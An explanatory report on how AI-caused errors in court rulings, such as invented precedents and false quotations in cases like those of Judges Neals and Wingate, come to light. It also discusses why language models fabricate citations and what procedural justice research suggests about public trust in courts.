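# How revealed AI errors in rulings affect public trust in courts

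## What is an AI error in a ruling, and what is trust in a court?

A court ruling is a decision in which a judge settles a dispute by finding the facts, naming the law that governs them and explaining the result. Since 2023, judges in several countries have issued rulings that contain invented precedents, false quotations or wrong facts because somebody relied on an artificial intelligence (AI) tool and did not check its output. Such a mistake becomes a *revealed AI error* once the parties or the public learn of it. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that Chuck Grassley, the chairman of the United States Senate Judiciary Committee, publicly criticized two US judges who published faulty rulings. Whether such errors reduce public trust in courts depends on the error and on what one means by trust, a word that covers several separate attitudes.

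People often have to infer that a mistake came from AI. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of decisions that deal with AI-fabricated material, and most of its entries from May 2026 list the AI tool only as "Implied". He also includes some rulings where people alleged that the judge had used AI but nobody confirmed it, and he calls including them a judgment call. A fake citation doesn't prove that a chatbot wrote it, either. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) points to a made-up citation that a federal court discussed in 2009. Because confessions are rare, an error counts as an AI error if it is credibly attributed to AI.

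### How AI gets into a ruling

Courts use two different technologies that are both called AI. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025), a comparison of courts in Brazil, China and the United States, distinguishes predictive AI, which finds patterns in past cases and uses them to make forecasts, from generative AI, which composes new text.

Judges may use generative AI for the reading and writing that surround a decision, such as asking a chatbot for precedents, condensing a long file or drafting part of an opinion. Heavy workloads are a large part of the appeal. The average Brazilian judge closes more than 2,000 cases a year, about 8.6 final rulings per working day, and the state court of Rio de Janeiro has developed its own generative assistant, Assis. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) reports that American federal judges have been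 exploring such tools for jury instructions, procedural histories and questions to ask at hearings. One magistrate judge in Florida used a tool during a hearing to research a question that had just come up.

In December 2025, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues emailed a short questionnaire to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active federal bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges, and 112 replied (*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, 2026). More than 60% of those who replied used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily, and 38.4% never did. The most common use was legal research (30.0%), followed by reviewing documents (15.5%). Only two judges (1.8%) said they used AI to draft documents filed in cases.

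The survey's response rate was 22.3%. The researchers give a margin of error of about nine percentage points, but this assumes that the judges who answered resemble those who did not. Without that assumption, the 69 judges who reported using a tool show only that the true share among the 502 could be as low as 14% (if none of the judges who didn't respond uses AI) or as high as 91% (if all of them do). Neither extreme is likely, but Jaitley and colleagues cannot tell whether the survey overstates or understates AI use, because enthusiasts may have been keener to reply or users may have preferred to keep quiet.

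The answers are also inconsistent. When asked later in the same questionnaire what they used AI for, 51% ticked "I don't use AI in my work", but fifteen of these judges had already named a tool they used, including three who used one weekly. Some may have forgotten, and others may not think of the AI search inside a legal database as AI. The researchers had deliberately left the term undefined.

An earlier survey suggested that state courts were slower to adopt AI. Of 443 state and local judges and court staff who responded in spring 2025, 17% said their court was using generative AI, according to LawNext's *U.S. State Courts Cautiously Approach AI Despite Efficiency Promises and Staffing Crises* (2025). The federal survey asked about judges' own use, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Outsiders can seldom see when courts use AI. In Brazil, only 5.5% of judges systematically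 disclose when they have used it, according to official data reported in Motta's *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* (2026).

The person using AI may not be the judge. Law clerks and interns do much of the research in a judge's chambers, and 39.8% of the federal judges said that others in their chambers used AI for it. Several did not know whether anyone did. One judge described a clerk who finished a legal memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write its own version. Ten of the 11 cases in the AI version were fake.

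A ruling can contain an AI error even when nobody at the court has used AI. This happens when a lawyer, or a person without a lawyer, files a brief citing an invented case, the other side misses it, and the judge relies on it. By November 2026, Charlotin's database held more than 2,000 decisions involving AI-fabricated material, most of them about people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). The court caught the problem in nearly all of these, but some fakes get through. One judge in the federal survey, who handles between 3,500 and 5,500 cases at a time, admitted being unlikely to spot a fake unless opposing counsel pointed it out. Charlotin's entry for *H. C. v. Contreras*, a California case of May 2026, lists both a lawyer and a judge as having used AI; the appeal court reversed the judgment.

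Predictive AI enters rulings through risk scores, numbers that estimate how likely a defendant is to miss court or commit another crime. Many American judges receive these scores in bail, sentencing and parole hearings, but the judge still makes the decision. In *Man and Machine*, a review of the research on these scores, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) found that they have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions so far. Most of the tools are traditional statistical formulas that only loosely count as AI.

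### Why language models invent authorities

A *hallucinated authority* is a case, quotation or statute that an AI tool invented and presented as real. The tool is nearly always a large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT. These models learn statistical patterns from a huge amount of text and generate new text that fits them.

This process works badly for legal citations. An American citation such as "995 F.2d 348" gives a volume, a series of law reports and a page. A model learns the fixed format easily, but the numbers follow no pattern, so it has to memorize them or look them up.

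Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace the problem to both stages of a model's training. In the first stage the model learns to imitate text. Kalai and colleagues compare this with an easier task, in which someone mixes true statements and plausible false ones half and half and the model has only to sort them. They prove that, roughly,

rate of false statements generated ≥ 2 × rate of sorting mistakes.

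So a model that would misclassify 10% of the statements should generate falsehoods at least about 20% of the time. This estimate leaves out two terms that the full inequality subtracts. One is small when plausible falsehoods far outnumber truths, and the other is small when the model's probabilities match its training text well. Models easily tell correct spelling from incorrect because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even when every statement it learned from was true. The page number of an obscure case is similarly hard to infer from patterns.

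In the second stage, developers refine the model, and the problem is how they test it. Most standard tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a one-in-ten chance of guessing a citation correctly scores 0.1 points on average if it guesses and zero if it answers "I don't know". Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests will get models that present guesses as facts.

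Experiments on legal questions fit this account. In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) asked 21 models to supply case authorities from memory. On the tasks that depended most on recall, 20 of the 21 gave concrete but misleading answers more than 94% of the time. Models do much better at ordinary drafting. Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight successive versions of ChatGPT and checked the more than 8,000 citations it produced. About 25% were fake in the GPT-3.5 versions and 1.23% in the best GPT-4o version of mid-2024, but the rate rose to 6.57% in GPT-5.1, the last version they tested, from late 2025. These figures are minimums because Liu and colleagues counted only citations that matched no real case or carried the wrong case's name.

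Connecting the model to a legal database helps because the model can look cases up, but errors remain. In a 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*, Varun Magesh and colleagues measured error rates of 17% to 33% in commercial legal research tools of this type. Those products are now a couple of years old. The remaining risk with such tools comes more from wrong summaries of real cases than from fake cases.

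### Which mistakes change the result

AI errors in rulings fall into four groups: invented law, misquoted law, wrong facts and wrong predictions. They differ a good deal in how harmful they are and how easy they are to find.

The best-known AI error is invented law, such as a citation to a fake case, and it often doesn't change the outcome. Charlotin told the news agency AFP that some lawyers still win despite the hallucinations in their briefs "because they were right on the merits" (Citizen Digital, *Courts cracking down on AI-assisted legal briefs*). Likewise, when a judge cites a fake case, the result still stands if real precedents support the same rule, but the ruling loses its legal basis if nothing else does. Either way, the error is easy to expose because anyone with access to a legal database can check whether the case exists.

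Misquotations of law range from trivial to serious. Liu and colleagues built test examples in which a dispute that "falls within those carve-outs" became one that "resides within those exclusions". The altered quotation is false, but it would not harm any litigant. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, built more harmful examples, such as changing "admissible if" to "admissible regardless of", which would let in evidence that the real decision keeps out. A quick search would find the real case and reassure the reader, so someone has to read the decision to catch the error. The best AI models that Demir and Canbaz tested as checkers classified up to 97% of claims correctly when given the whole opinion, but they were worse at detecting missing support than direct contradictions.

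Wrong facts may be the most dangerous kind of AI error for an individual litigant. One judge in the federal survey had heard from a colleague whose AI summary of a transcript included a witness who never testified. Catching that error would take the case record or someone who was in the room, because a legal database would not show it. Appeal courts also tend to defer to the trial judge on questions of fact, so factual errors are harder to undo.

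Risk scores can produce wrong predictions. A false positive can keep someone in jail who would not have committed a crime, and a false negative can free someone who goes on to commit one. Both are common. One standard measure of accuracy is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who reoffends than to one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six bail tools with values between 0.64 and 0.73. An individual false positive almost never comes to light, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The prediction errors that the public hears about are therefore mostly false negatives, in which a released defendant reoffends.

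Public reaction to an AI error may not match its legal importance. A made-up case is easier to convey in a headline than a subtly misstated holding, even if the misstatement decided the lawsuit. Judges seem to find fabrication embarrassing whether or not it affects the outcome. One respondent in the federal survey wrote that after publishing an opinion with hallucinated citations, "I'd have to give serious consideration to resigning."

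### What people mean by trust in a court

Officials usually speak of "public confidence". The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's October 2026 *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which covers England and Wales, requires judges' use of AI to maintain this confidence. Researchers who study courts divide the idea into narrower concepts. The sample questions below follow the forms pollsters and political scientists commonly use.

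| Term | Meaning | Sample question |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | The expectation that a court will act honestly and competently when one cannot check its work | Can the courts usually be trusted to make decisions that are right for the country? |
| Confidence | An overall rating of the court as an institution | How much confidence do you have in the courts: a great deal, quite a lot, some or very little? |
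| Legitimacy | The belief that a court has the right to decide and that people should obey its decisions | Should people obey a court's decision even when they think it is wrong? |
| Specific support | Approval of a court's particular decisions or recent performance | Do you approve of the way the court has been doing its job? |
| Diffuse support | Lasting loyalty to the court as an institution, which can survive decisions one dislikes | If the court kept making decisions that most people disagreed with, would it be better to abolish it? |

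The political scientist David Easton drew the distinction between specific and diffuse support in the 1960s, for governments in general. He wanted to explain why people put up with institutions whose decisions they dislike, and his answer was diffuse support, a reserve of goodwill that does not depend on the latest result. Many scholars treat diffuse support and legitimacy as nearly the same thing and measure one by asking about the other. Trust and confidence are looser terms. A person who answers "very little" to the confidence question may be thinking of last week's news or of a lifelong view of judges, and researchers cannot tell which from the answer.

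Suppose a tenant reads that a local judge's eviction order cited two cases that do not exist. A week earlier, the tenant would have said the court was doing a good job, but now says it is not. The tenant's specific support for the court has fallen, and trust in that judge probably has too. But the same tenant may still think that people must obey eviction orders until a higher court overturns them, and may find the idea of abolishing the court absurd. In that case, legitimacy and diffuse support have not changed. If an appeal court then overturns the order, the tenant might even think better of the system as a whole.

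Conversely, a landlord who wins because of the fake cases may be delighted with the decision and still conclude that a court that works this way should not be deciding anything.

Approval can shift with a single news story, whereas loyalty to an institution builds up over years, from upbringing and experience. One story seldom changes that loyalty much, though a long run of them might. An experiment that shows people one AI error and then asks how much they trust the judge therefore measures something close to specific support, and a steep drop on that question is weak evidence that anyone would stop obeying courts.

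## Which AI errors in rulings have come to light, and how?

Judges rarely explain how a false citation got into a ruling. Two US federal judges did so in October 2025 after a senator wrote to them, and their cases are the best documented so far. Most other known errors are on record because an appeal court described them, often without deciding whether AI was the cause.

### Two federal rulings withdrawn in July 2025

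On June 30, 2025, Julien Neals, a district judge in New Jersey, refused to dismiss a lawsuit in which shareholders of the drug company CorMedix accused its directors and officers of misleading them. Three weeks later, a lawyer for the company sent Neals a letter listing mistakes in the opinion. Senator Chuck Grassley (2025) later summarized them in a letter to the judge. The opinion attributed quotes to earlier decisions that did not contain them. It got the outcomes of some cases backwards, reporting that a judge had allowed a lawsuit to proceed when the judge had dismissed it. It also attributed two statements to the defendants that its own sources did not contain, including one that CorMedix had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing", a serious error in a lawsuit about what the company told its investors.

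The company's lawyer did not mention AI, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*. The ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* reported that the company also did not ask Neals to reconsider the result. The next day, July 23, Neals told the clerk to remove the opinion from the docket, the public record of filings in a case. His notice said only that the court had entered the opinion "in error" and that another would follow. Neals issued the new opinion on August 19 and again refused to dismiss the lawsuit.

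The second ruling had more wrong with it. On July 20, 2025, Henry Wingate, a district judge in Mississippi, issued a temporary restraining order, which blocks something for a short time until the court can hear full argument. It stopped the state from enforcing House Bill 1193, a new law restricting diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs in public schools and colleges. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*, lists the errors that a federal appeal court later found in the order:

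- It named as plaintiffs 11 people and organizations that had never joined the case. The Mississippi Library Association was one of them, according to Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*.
- It quoted four phrases from the law, among them "institutional bias", that the law does not contain.
- It asserted without evidence that three colleges or universities had already cancelled programs because of the law.
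- It cited sworn declarations by four people who appear nowhere in the record.

The state's lawyers pointed out errors on July 22. A day later Wingate replaced the order with a corrected version, still dated July 20. The state then asked him to put the original back on the docket, marked as superseded. He refused on August 1, called the mistakes "clerical" and wrote, "No further explanation is warranted."

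### What the judges admitted

By then the press suspected AI in both cases. Reuters had quoted an unnamed person saying that a temporary assistant in Neals's court had used an AI platform. On October 6, Grassley asked each judge whether anyone had used generative AI on any version of the ruling or given it confidential information. He also asked who had checked the citations, what had caused each mistake and why the original had disappeared from the docket.

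In his letter to Wingate, Grassley (2025) asked how the judge's "clerical" mistakes differed from those of a lawyer in another of his cases. A magistrate judge had recently made that lawyer explain under oath how nonexistent authorities had got into a brief.

Neals (2025) replied on October 20 that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research. The intern had told nobody and had broken the rules of both the law school and Neals's chambers, though the chambers' rules were unwritten until then. Wingate (2025) replied a day later that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to pull together public information from the docket. He explained that he had used "clerical" to mean that someone failed to check certain information, and that the core legal reasoning was sound.

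Both judges said an early draft had reached the docket by accident before the usual checks, which Neals blamed on "human error" and Wingate on "a lapse in human oversight". A Perplexity spokesperson quoted in FedScoop's *Use of Perplexity, ChatGPT behind error-ridden orders, federal judges say* similarly advised users to check the tool's work, and put its inaccuracy that day at 1.84%.

The two letters share several sentences almost word for word, including the statement that the draft "should have never been docketed". The judges probably worked from the same advice, so it would be a mistake to treat the letters as independent accounts. No outside investigator tested their explanations.

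At least in Wingate's case, the explanation is also incomplete. On October 22, 2026, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Mississippi, found that the corrected order also cited a case that does not exist. The news site Mississippi Today had publicly questioned that citation in July 2025. Posting the wrong draft does not explain an error in the replacement. Either the replacement also went out unchecked, or the checks missed a fake case. Wingate's letter, written three months after the news site raised the problem, does not mention it.

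The Fifth Circuit threw out the longer-lasting injunction that Wingate had since issued against the same law, and it ordered the district court to give the case to another judge. Its opinion described "sloppy edicts" full of "falsehoods and fabrications", as quoted in Law360's *'Grave Errors': 5th Circ. Boots Judge After AI 'Botch Job'*. Another reason for the ruling was that the majority thought Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedents. One of the three judges joined only the final paragraph, which contained the result. The court did not decide whether the law is constitutional, but Mississippi can enforce it again while the lawsuit continues.

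### The fight over the missing orders

Grassley objected to both the errors in the rulings and the rulings' removal. Both judges answered that they had removed them to protect the public, because someone without a lawyer might have mistaken a flawed opinion for good law and cited it. They also pointed out that the docket still showed that a ruling had been issued and removed, and that the clerk's office keeps a copy.

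A "withdrawn" or "superseded" label would have dealt with the reasonable worry about stray citations, and the state had asked Wingate for one. Outsiders can compare the versions only because the defendants in each case attached the original to a later filing. Judge Jerry Smith, who wrote the Fifth Circuit's opinion, said the court was "lucky" that Mississippi's lawyers had done so.

Grassley's criticism fits Wingate better than Neals. The senator wrote that Neals's August opinion did not mention the withdrawn one, but Neals quoted a footnote from the August opinion saying that the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion". The footnote did not mention that the draft contained false quotations or that ChatGPT was involved. Neither judge officially mentioned AI until three months after the withdrawals.

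In a later speech, published in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, Grassley said that the judges' refusal to accept responsibility had "eroded public confidence" in the courts. He offered no evidence for this claim, though it may be true.

### Fake cases that lawyers brought in

In Neals's and Wingate's courts, the errors started with the judge's own staff. In three other American cases, the court's order repeated a hallucinated authority, or what looks very much like one, from one side's filings. This can happen easily because a busy trial judge often asks one of the lawyers to write up the order after a hearing, then reads and signs it.

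The first case is a divorce in Georgia. The husband had published a notice of the divorce instead of having the papers delivered to his wife, and the court ended the marriage in July 2022. The wife, who had moved to Texas, asked the court to reopen the case, arguing that he had not tried hard enough to find her. The trial court refused, relying on two cases that do not exist. The husband's lawyer had cited both in an earlier filing and appears to have drafted the order as well.

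The wife pointed this out on appeal. The husband's lawyer ignored the point and filed a brief in which 11 of the 15 case citations were fictitious or irrelevant. One of the fictitious cases supported a request that the wife pay his legal fees. The appeal court canceled the order, told the trial court to hold a new hearing and fined the lawyer $2,500, the maximum (Watkins, *Shahid v. Esaam*, 2025). The court had agreed on July 18, 2024, to hear the appeal (Court of Appeals of Georgia, *Nimat Shahid v. Sufyan Esaam*, 2024). It ruled on June 30, 2025, so the faulty order stood for at least 11 months.

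Watkins made no finding about "who (or what)" had put the fake cases into the order, and said the court could only speculate that AI had written the brief. A footnote offers weak statistical support for that idea: 73% of the brief's citations were bogus, and researchers had found that general-purpose language models went wrong at least 75% of the time on questions about a court's core ruling. These rates measure different things, bad citations in a single brief and wrong answers to test questions, so there is no reason to expect them to match.

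In the San Diego case, two former domestic partners disagreed over whether one of them could share custody of a dog. A court commissioner, who hears cases in place of a judge, heard the dispute in September 2024. The appeal opinion, reproduced in full in the State Bar of California's *Is the Use of AI a Choice?*, traces how the fake cases spread. The partner who had the dog cited a supposed California Supreme Court decision called *Marriage of Twigg*, which she had found in a Reddit article by a blogger who goes by Sassafras Patterdale. Her lawyer, who was also her cousin, cited *Twigg* in a letter, along with another case that does not exist as cited. The commissioner ruled for her and told the losing side's lawyer to write up the order. That lawyer included both cases without looking them up, and the commissioner signed the order.

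The man who lost appealed, but he noticed the problem only after the court had dismissed his appeal as late and denied his first request to revive it. When he said that the cases were invented, the winner's lawyer called *Twigg* "legitimate" and supplied more details, also false, including a date of decision and two further citations. She later conceded that they may have come from AI tools.

One of her excuses was that she had seen the citations in the court's own record and assumed someone had vetted them. James Mixon, an attorney at another California appeal court, calls this "citation laundering" in *Citation Laundering* (2026). A fake case gains credibility each time it appears in a real legal document, and a court order is about the most credible document it could appear in.

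The appeals court held in March 2026 that relying on fictional cases is an abuse of a judge's discretion, and it fined the winner's lawyer $5,000. But it left the order in place because the loser's own lawyer had drafted the order and never objected, which forfeited the complaint. The commissioner has since become a Superior Court judge, according to the Daily Journal's *Commissioner, now judge, approved order with fake AI case citations* (2026).

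Neither the Georgia wife nor the man in San Diego had a transcript of the hearing, and appeals normally fail without one. The Georgia court excused the missing transcript because the fake cases in the order were enough to show an error. The California court made no such exception, so a litigant whose ruling rests on invented law may not get a new one.

The third case is harder to attribute to haste. In the California Court of Appeal's *H. C. v. Contreras* (2026), a mother in Fresno had asked for a restraining order to protect her son from his father. After four days of evidence, the father's lawyer filed a closing brief that cited a nonexistent case and misstated the legal definition of abuse. The mother's lawyer told the judge about both mistakes before the ruling. The judge then ruled for the father in words copied from the brief, changing the mother's first name to "Mother" but repeating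 a typo, a missing space after a section symbol.

Of the two mistakes, the misstated definition probably did more harm. The December 2024 ruling required fear of imminent serious injury, but under California law that is only one of four kinds of abuse, any of which is enough. The appeal court reversed the ruling in May 2026 and sent the case to a new judge. By then the mother had gone 17 months without a ruling that applied the right test.

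Charlotin's database lists the judge in this case as an AI user, but nothing in the appeal opinion suggests that the judge used AI. The opinion never mentions AI, and the evidence in it points to copying and pasting from a brief. The father's lawyer may well have used a chatbot, in which case this is still a revealed AI error.

### Cases where the role of AI is in doubt

The case with the most money at stake is in Quebec. In March 2026 the newspaper La Presse reported that a Superior Court judgment in a commercial fraud case, worth more than $120 million, cited case law that does not exist. The defendants have appealed, alleging that the judgment includes fake Supreme Court of Canada decisions. According to National's *Where's the source for this?*, nobody has confirmed that AI was involved. Anyone can look up the citations to check whether the decisions exist, but whether AI was used depends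 on what happened in the judge's office, and an appeal court can overturn the judgment without establishing that.

Six months later, the press still described AI use in the case as an open question, according to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026). The affair still added urgency to the guidelines that Quebec's courts issued that September. In a clearer case, from private arbitration, Quebec's Superior Court set aside an award based on nonexistent references, as BLG's *The Superior Court of Québec sets aside an arbitral award* (2026) describes.

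In Spain, by contrast, a judge clearly used AI, but it is not clear that the judgment contained an error. The judge, who sat on a provincial court, uploaded the case file to ChatGPT, asked it questions while drafting the judgment and forgot to delete the questions from the final text. The official in charge of the disciplinary case accused the judge of avoiding the duty to decide and proposed a 15-day suspension and a fine of 501 euros. The public prosecutor's office saw no disciplinary offense and asked for the case to be dropped. The decision was still pending in mid-May 2026, according to apd.cat's *The CGPJ opens proceedings against a judge who used ChatGPT* (2026).

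The questions left in the Spanish judgment are a slip by the judge, and they show only that a chatbot was used. The accusation does not depend on any invented law or wrong fact, so strictly the case reveals AI use rather than an AI error. The public may not care about the difference, though, because a judgment with a chatbot conversation in it looks bad even if all its law is correct.

The weakest report concerns Oklahoma. The Queens Daily Eagle's *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors* (2026) mentions in one sentence that a judge there admitted issuing fictitious citations from AI. It names neither the judge nor the case, so the report is only a lead. Courts in India and in the Argentine province of Chubut have also dealt with faulty rulings.

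### Who finds the errors

| Ruling | How the error got in | Who exposed it | How long it stood |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey shareholder case | An intern used ChatGPT | The side that lost the motion | 23 days |
| Mississippi DEI case | A clerk used Perplexity | The losing side, and a news site for the fake case | 3 days for most errors; the fake case survived the correction |
| Georgia divorce | A lawyer's filing | The losing side | At least 11 months |
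| San Diego dog custody | The winner's filings | The losing side, late | The order remains in force |
| Fresno restraining order | The winner's closing brief | The losing side, before the ruling | 17 months |
| Quebec fraud case | Unknown | The losing side, on appeal | Appeal pending |

In all six cases, someone on the losing side complained. The winner has no reason to look for fake citations in a favorable ruling, and the judge has moved on to other cases.

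Courts may catch some of their own mistakes before issuing a ruling. If a clerk spots a fake case in a draft and deletes it, the ruling does not contain that error and there is nothing to reveal. The known incidents therefore show who catches the errors that get past a court's checks, but not how well those checks work.

The two federal judges acted within a day of hearing from the lawyers, while the Georgia and Fresno litigants had to appeal. A letter works only if the judge is willing to act on it, and the Fresno judge used the fake case despite being warned.

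Finding an error does not always reveal its cause. The opposing lawyers could show that a quotation was false, but they could not see an intern's ChatGPT history. Finding out where Neals's errors came from took an anonymous source and then a senator. Appeal courts are poorly placed to investigate causes because they normally work from the written record and do not take new evidence. The Georgia court gave that as its reason for not saying who had inserted the fake cases.

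### Why nobody can count them

Charlotin's total is no guide to how often judges get things wrong because of AI, since the court caught the fake in nearly all of those decisions. The rulings in which a court *adopted* a fake are a small group, and their number depends on how many such rulings exist and on how likely each one is to come to light:

known cases = actual cases × share that comes to light.

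Nobody has a good estimate of what share of rulings with AI errors come to light, so the number of known cases is a poor guide to the total. If ten are known, the total would be 20 if half come to light, but 1,000 if only one in a hundred does.

The share may be low. Grassley said in his speech that both federal errors arose in cases with well-funded parties who could push back, and he feared that the truth might never have come out if the victim had been poor or had no lawyer. CorMedix had a large law firm and Mississippi had its attorney general. A tenant facing eviction usually has neither, and if the tenant doesn't turn up, there is no opponent to read the order. The Georgia and Fresno errors reached the public through appeals, which many litigants can't afford.

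Fake citations are much easier to find than wrong facts, so they are probably overrepresented among the known incidents. The factual errors in Wingate's order were unusually easy to spot because Mississippi's lawyers knew who the plaintiffs were.

Nobody has established that AI caused some of the errors in the count, such as those in the Quebec judgment and the Georgia order, so they may not belong there. Including them would inflate the count, while undetected cases lower it, and there is no reason to think the two effects cancel out.

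Trends in known cases are also hard to interpret. After the publicity of 2025, lawyers who lose have good reason to check every citation in a ruling against a database, and reporters have reason to write about the errors they find. Known cases would therefore rise even if judges were making no more mistakes than before.

Official investigations might establish what caused more of these errors. A bill introduced in the New York State Senate in November 2026 would have the state's judicial conduct commission investigate judges whose orders contain fabricated legal authority and determine whether the fabrication affected the outcome. Someone would still have to notice the fabrication before the commission could investigate.

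## Why do people accept courts' decisions, and what would an AI error damage?

A court that settles a dispute usually disappoints at least one side, so it relies on people accepting decisions they dislike. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied why people accept them. The leading explanation, procedural justice theory, is that people judge a court largely by how fairly it reached its decision, regardless of whether they won. On this view, an AI error could reduce trust in a court even when the result was right. There are two rival explanations. One is that people mainly mind wrong results, and the other is that long-standing loyalty protects courts from the effects of single mistakes.

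### Control over the process

The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker ran the founding experiments. They distinguished decision control, power over the final result, from process control, power over the evidence and arguments that the decision-maker hears. In *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, a review of the field, MacCoun (2005) uses this distinction to sort familiar procedures. In bargaining, the parties keep both kinds of control. In an adversarial trial, where each side presents its own case, they give decision control to the judge but keep process control. They have neither kind when an autocratic judge runs the whole inquiry.

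Most of the experiments gave students an imaginary dispute and asked which procedure they would want. *Procedure* (LaTour, Houlden and colleagues, 1976) describes one in which some students knew that the evidence favored them, some knew that it was against them, and some did not know which side it favored. Of five procedures, all three groups liked the adversarial one best and bargaining least. Students with weak evidence were more reluctant than those with strong evidence to give control to a third party. Later studies found the same preference for adversarial procedures in European countries where judges lead the inquiry, so it is probably not just an American preference.

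Thibaut and Walker thought people wanted process control because controlling the evidence gave them a better chance of a fair result.

### Treatment as a sign of standing

The psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler thought this explanation was incomplete. In a study that Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley published in 1990, an experimenter set students a target for a task. One group gave its views before the experimenter chose the target, a second gave them only afterwards, and a third gave none. The students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke too late to change the target still rated it fairer than those who never spoke did. Feelings of control accounted for only some of the benefit of having a say.

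Lind and Tyler explained the rest by arguing that people judge their standing in a group by how its authorities treat them. Their standing matters to them because they depend on groups that could also exploit or exclude them. When a judge listens politely, a litigant takes it as a sign that the community counts her as a full member.

How courts treat people can matter to them even when money or prison is at stake. In the 1980s, New Jersey sent smaller car-accident lawsuits to compulsory arbitration, hoping to save court time, but the number of hearings went up. The share of cases settled privately fell from 92% to 45%, because litigants who would otherwise have settled took the hearing instead. MacCoun, who helped evaluate the program, reports that the reason they gave most often was to tell their side of the story, which they rated above winning.

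Tyler and Sevier (2014), in *How Do the Courts Create Popular Legitimacy?*, set out the four elements that researchers now use:

- **Voice:** people can tell their side before the authority decides.
- **Neutrality:** the authority applies rules consistently to the facts and explains how it did so.
- **Respect:** the authority treats people with dignity and honors their rights.
- **Trustworthy motives:** the authority sincerely tries to do right by the people in front of it.

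MacCoun stresses that if people value being heard for its own sake, a court could win their trust by letting them talk and then ignoring them. The students who spoke too late to affect the decision still felt better about it. So people's trust in a court is not good evidence that the court deserves it.

### What people in Chicago minded

Tyler tested the theory outside the laboratory by surveying 1,575 randomly chosen Chicago residents by telephone in spring 1984 and reinterviewing 804 of them a year later. The study became his book *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). *Understanding Legal Compliance*, Hamilton's 1991 review of the book, summarizes its argument that people obey the law mainly because they think they should, either because their own morals agree with it or because they regard the authorities as legitimate. In this account, legitimacy depends heavily on whether the authorities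 follow fair procedures, and people judge procedures mostly by things other than the result, such as whether they had a chance to speak.

The second round of interviews helped Tyler check whether people's views of the police and courts came before their obedience to the law or after it. Their views in 1984 predicted their obedience a year later better than their early obedience predicted their later views, as one would expect if fairness affects obedience. Hamilton praised the data but warned that other causal models might fit them equally well, and that the year-to-year results most needed replication.

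Tyler (1988), in *What Is Procedural Justice?*, studied what people meant by "fair", using the 652 people in the first round who had recently had substantial dealings with the police or courts. He estimated how strongly each of eight judgments was associated with feeling fairly treated when the other seven stayed the same. A weight of 0.30 means that a rise of one standard deviation in that judgment went with a rise of 0.30 standard deviations in perceived fairness.

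| Judgment about the authority | Weight, police and courts | Weight, courts only |
|---|---|---|
| Tried hard to be fair | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Was honest | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Was polite and respected rights | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Gave the person a say | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Made decisions of good quality | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Left a way to correct errors | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Was unbiased | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Was consistent with other cases | 0.04 | 0.04 |

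People who had been to court cared more about the quality of decisions and the chance to correct errors than people who had dealt with the police did. An AI error affects these two items most directly, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Only about 150 of the 652 respondents had been to court, and Tyler used a lenient statistical test for the difference. His "quality" questions asked whether the authorities had got the information they needed and had tried to bring the problem into the open. He did not ask how people would feel about a judge who got the law wrong.

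Tyler also found that the fairness of the outcome had more weight than the fairness of the procedure in people's satisfaction with the outcome (0.44 against 0.33), but less weight in their ratings of the authorities (0.23 against 0.43 on average).

### One invented precedent

Suppose a builder sues a homeowner over an unpaid bill and loses. A month later, the builder finds out that the ruling relied on a precedent that an AI tool invented. What would she learn from this about each of the four elements?

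A fake citation seems to leave her voice intact, because she testified and her lawyer argued. But people also want the judge to take account of what they say, and if the ruling came from an unchecked AI draft, she has reason to doubt that anyone did. The damage also depends on who introduced the fake case. If it came from the homeowner's brief, her lawyer had a chance to look it up and object, but neither side could argue about a case that first appeared in the ruling. She would then have lost some of the process control that an adversarial trial is supposed to give her.

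The error does more damage to neutrality. Judges are supposed to explain which law they applied, and this explanation was false. If no real case supports the rule, the judge also held the builder to a standard that other litigants do not face. A chatbot could as easily have invented a case that helped her, so this isn't favoritism, but she may still suspect it because the mistake benefited her opponent.

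The damage to respect and trustworthy motives could be even greater. The effort to be fair had the largest weight in Chicago, and an invented case is unusually good evidence of a lack of effort. A judge cannot have read a case that does not exist, and a search would have shown that it didn't, whereas a judge who misreads a real precedent has probably at least opened it. So the builder knows that nobody did a basic check, and she may conclude that the court did not think her case was worth five minutes. That could be unfair to a judge with thousands of open cases, who may care a great deal and still skip the check.

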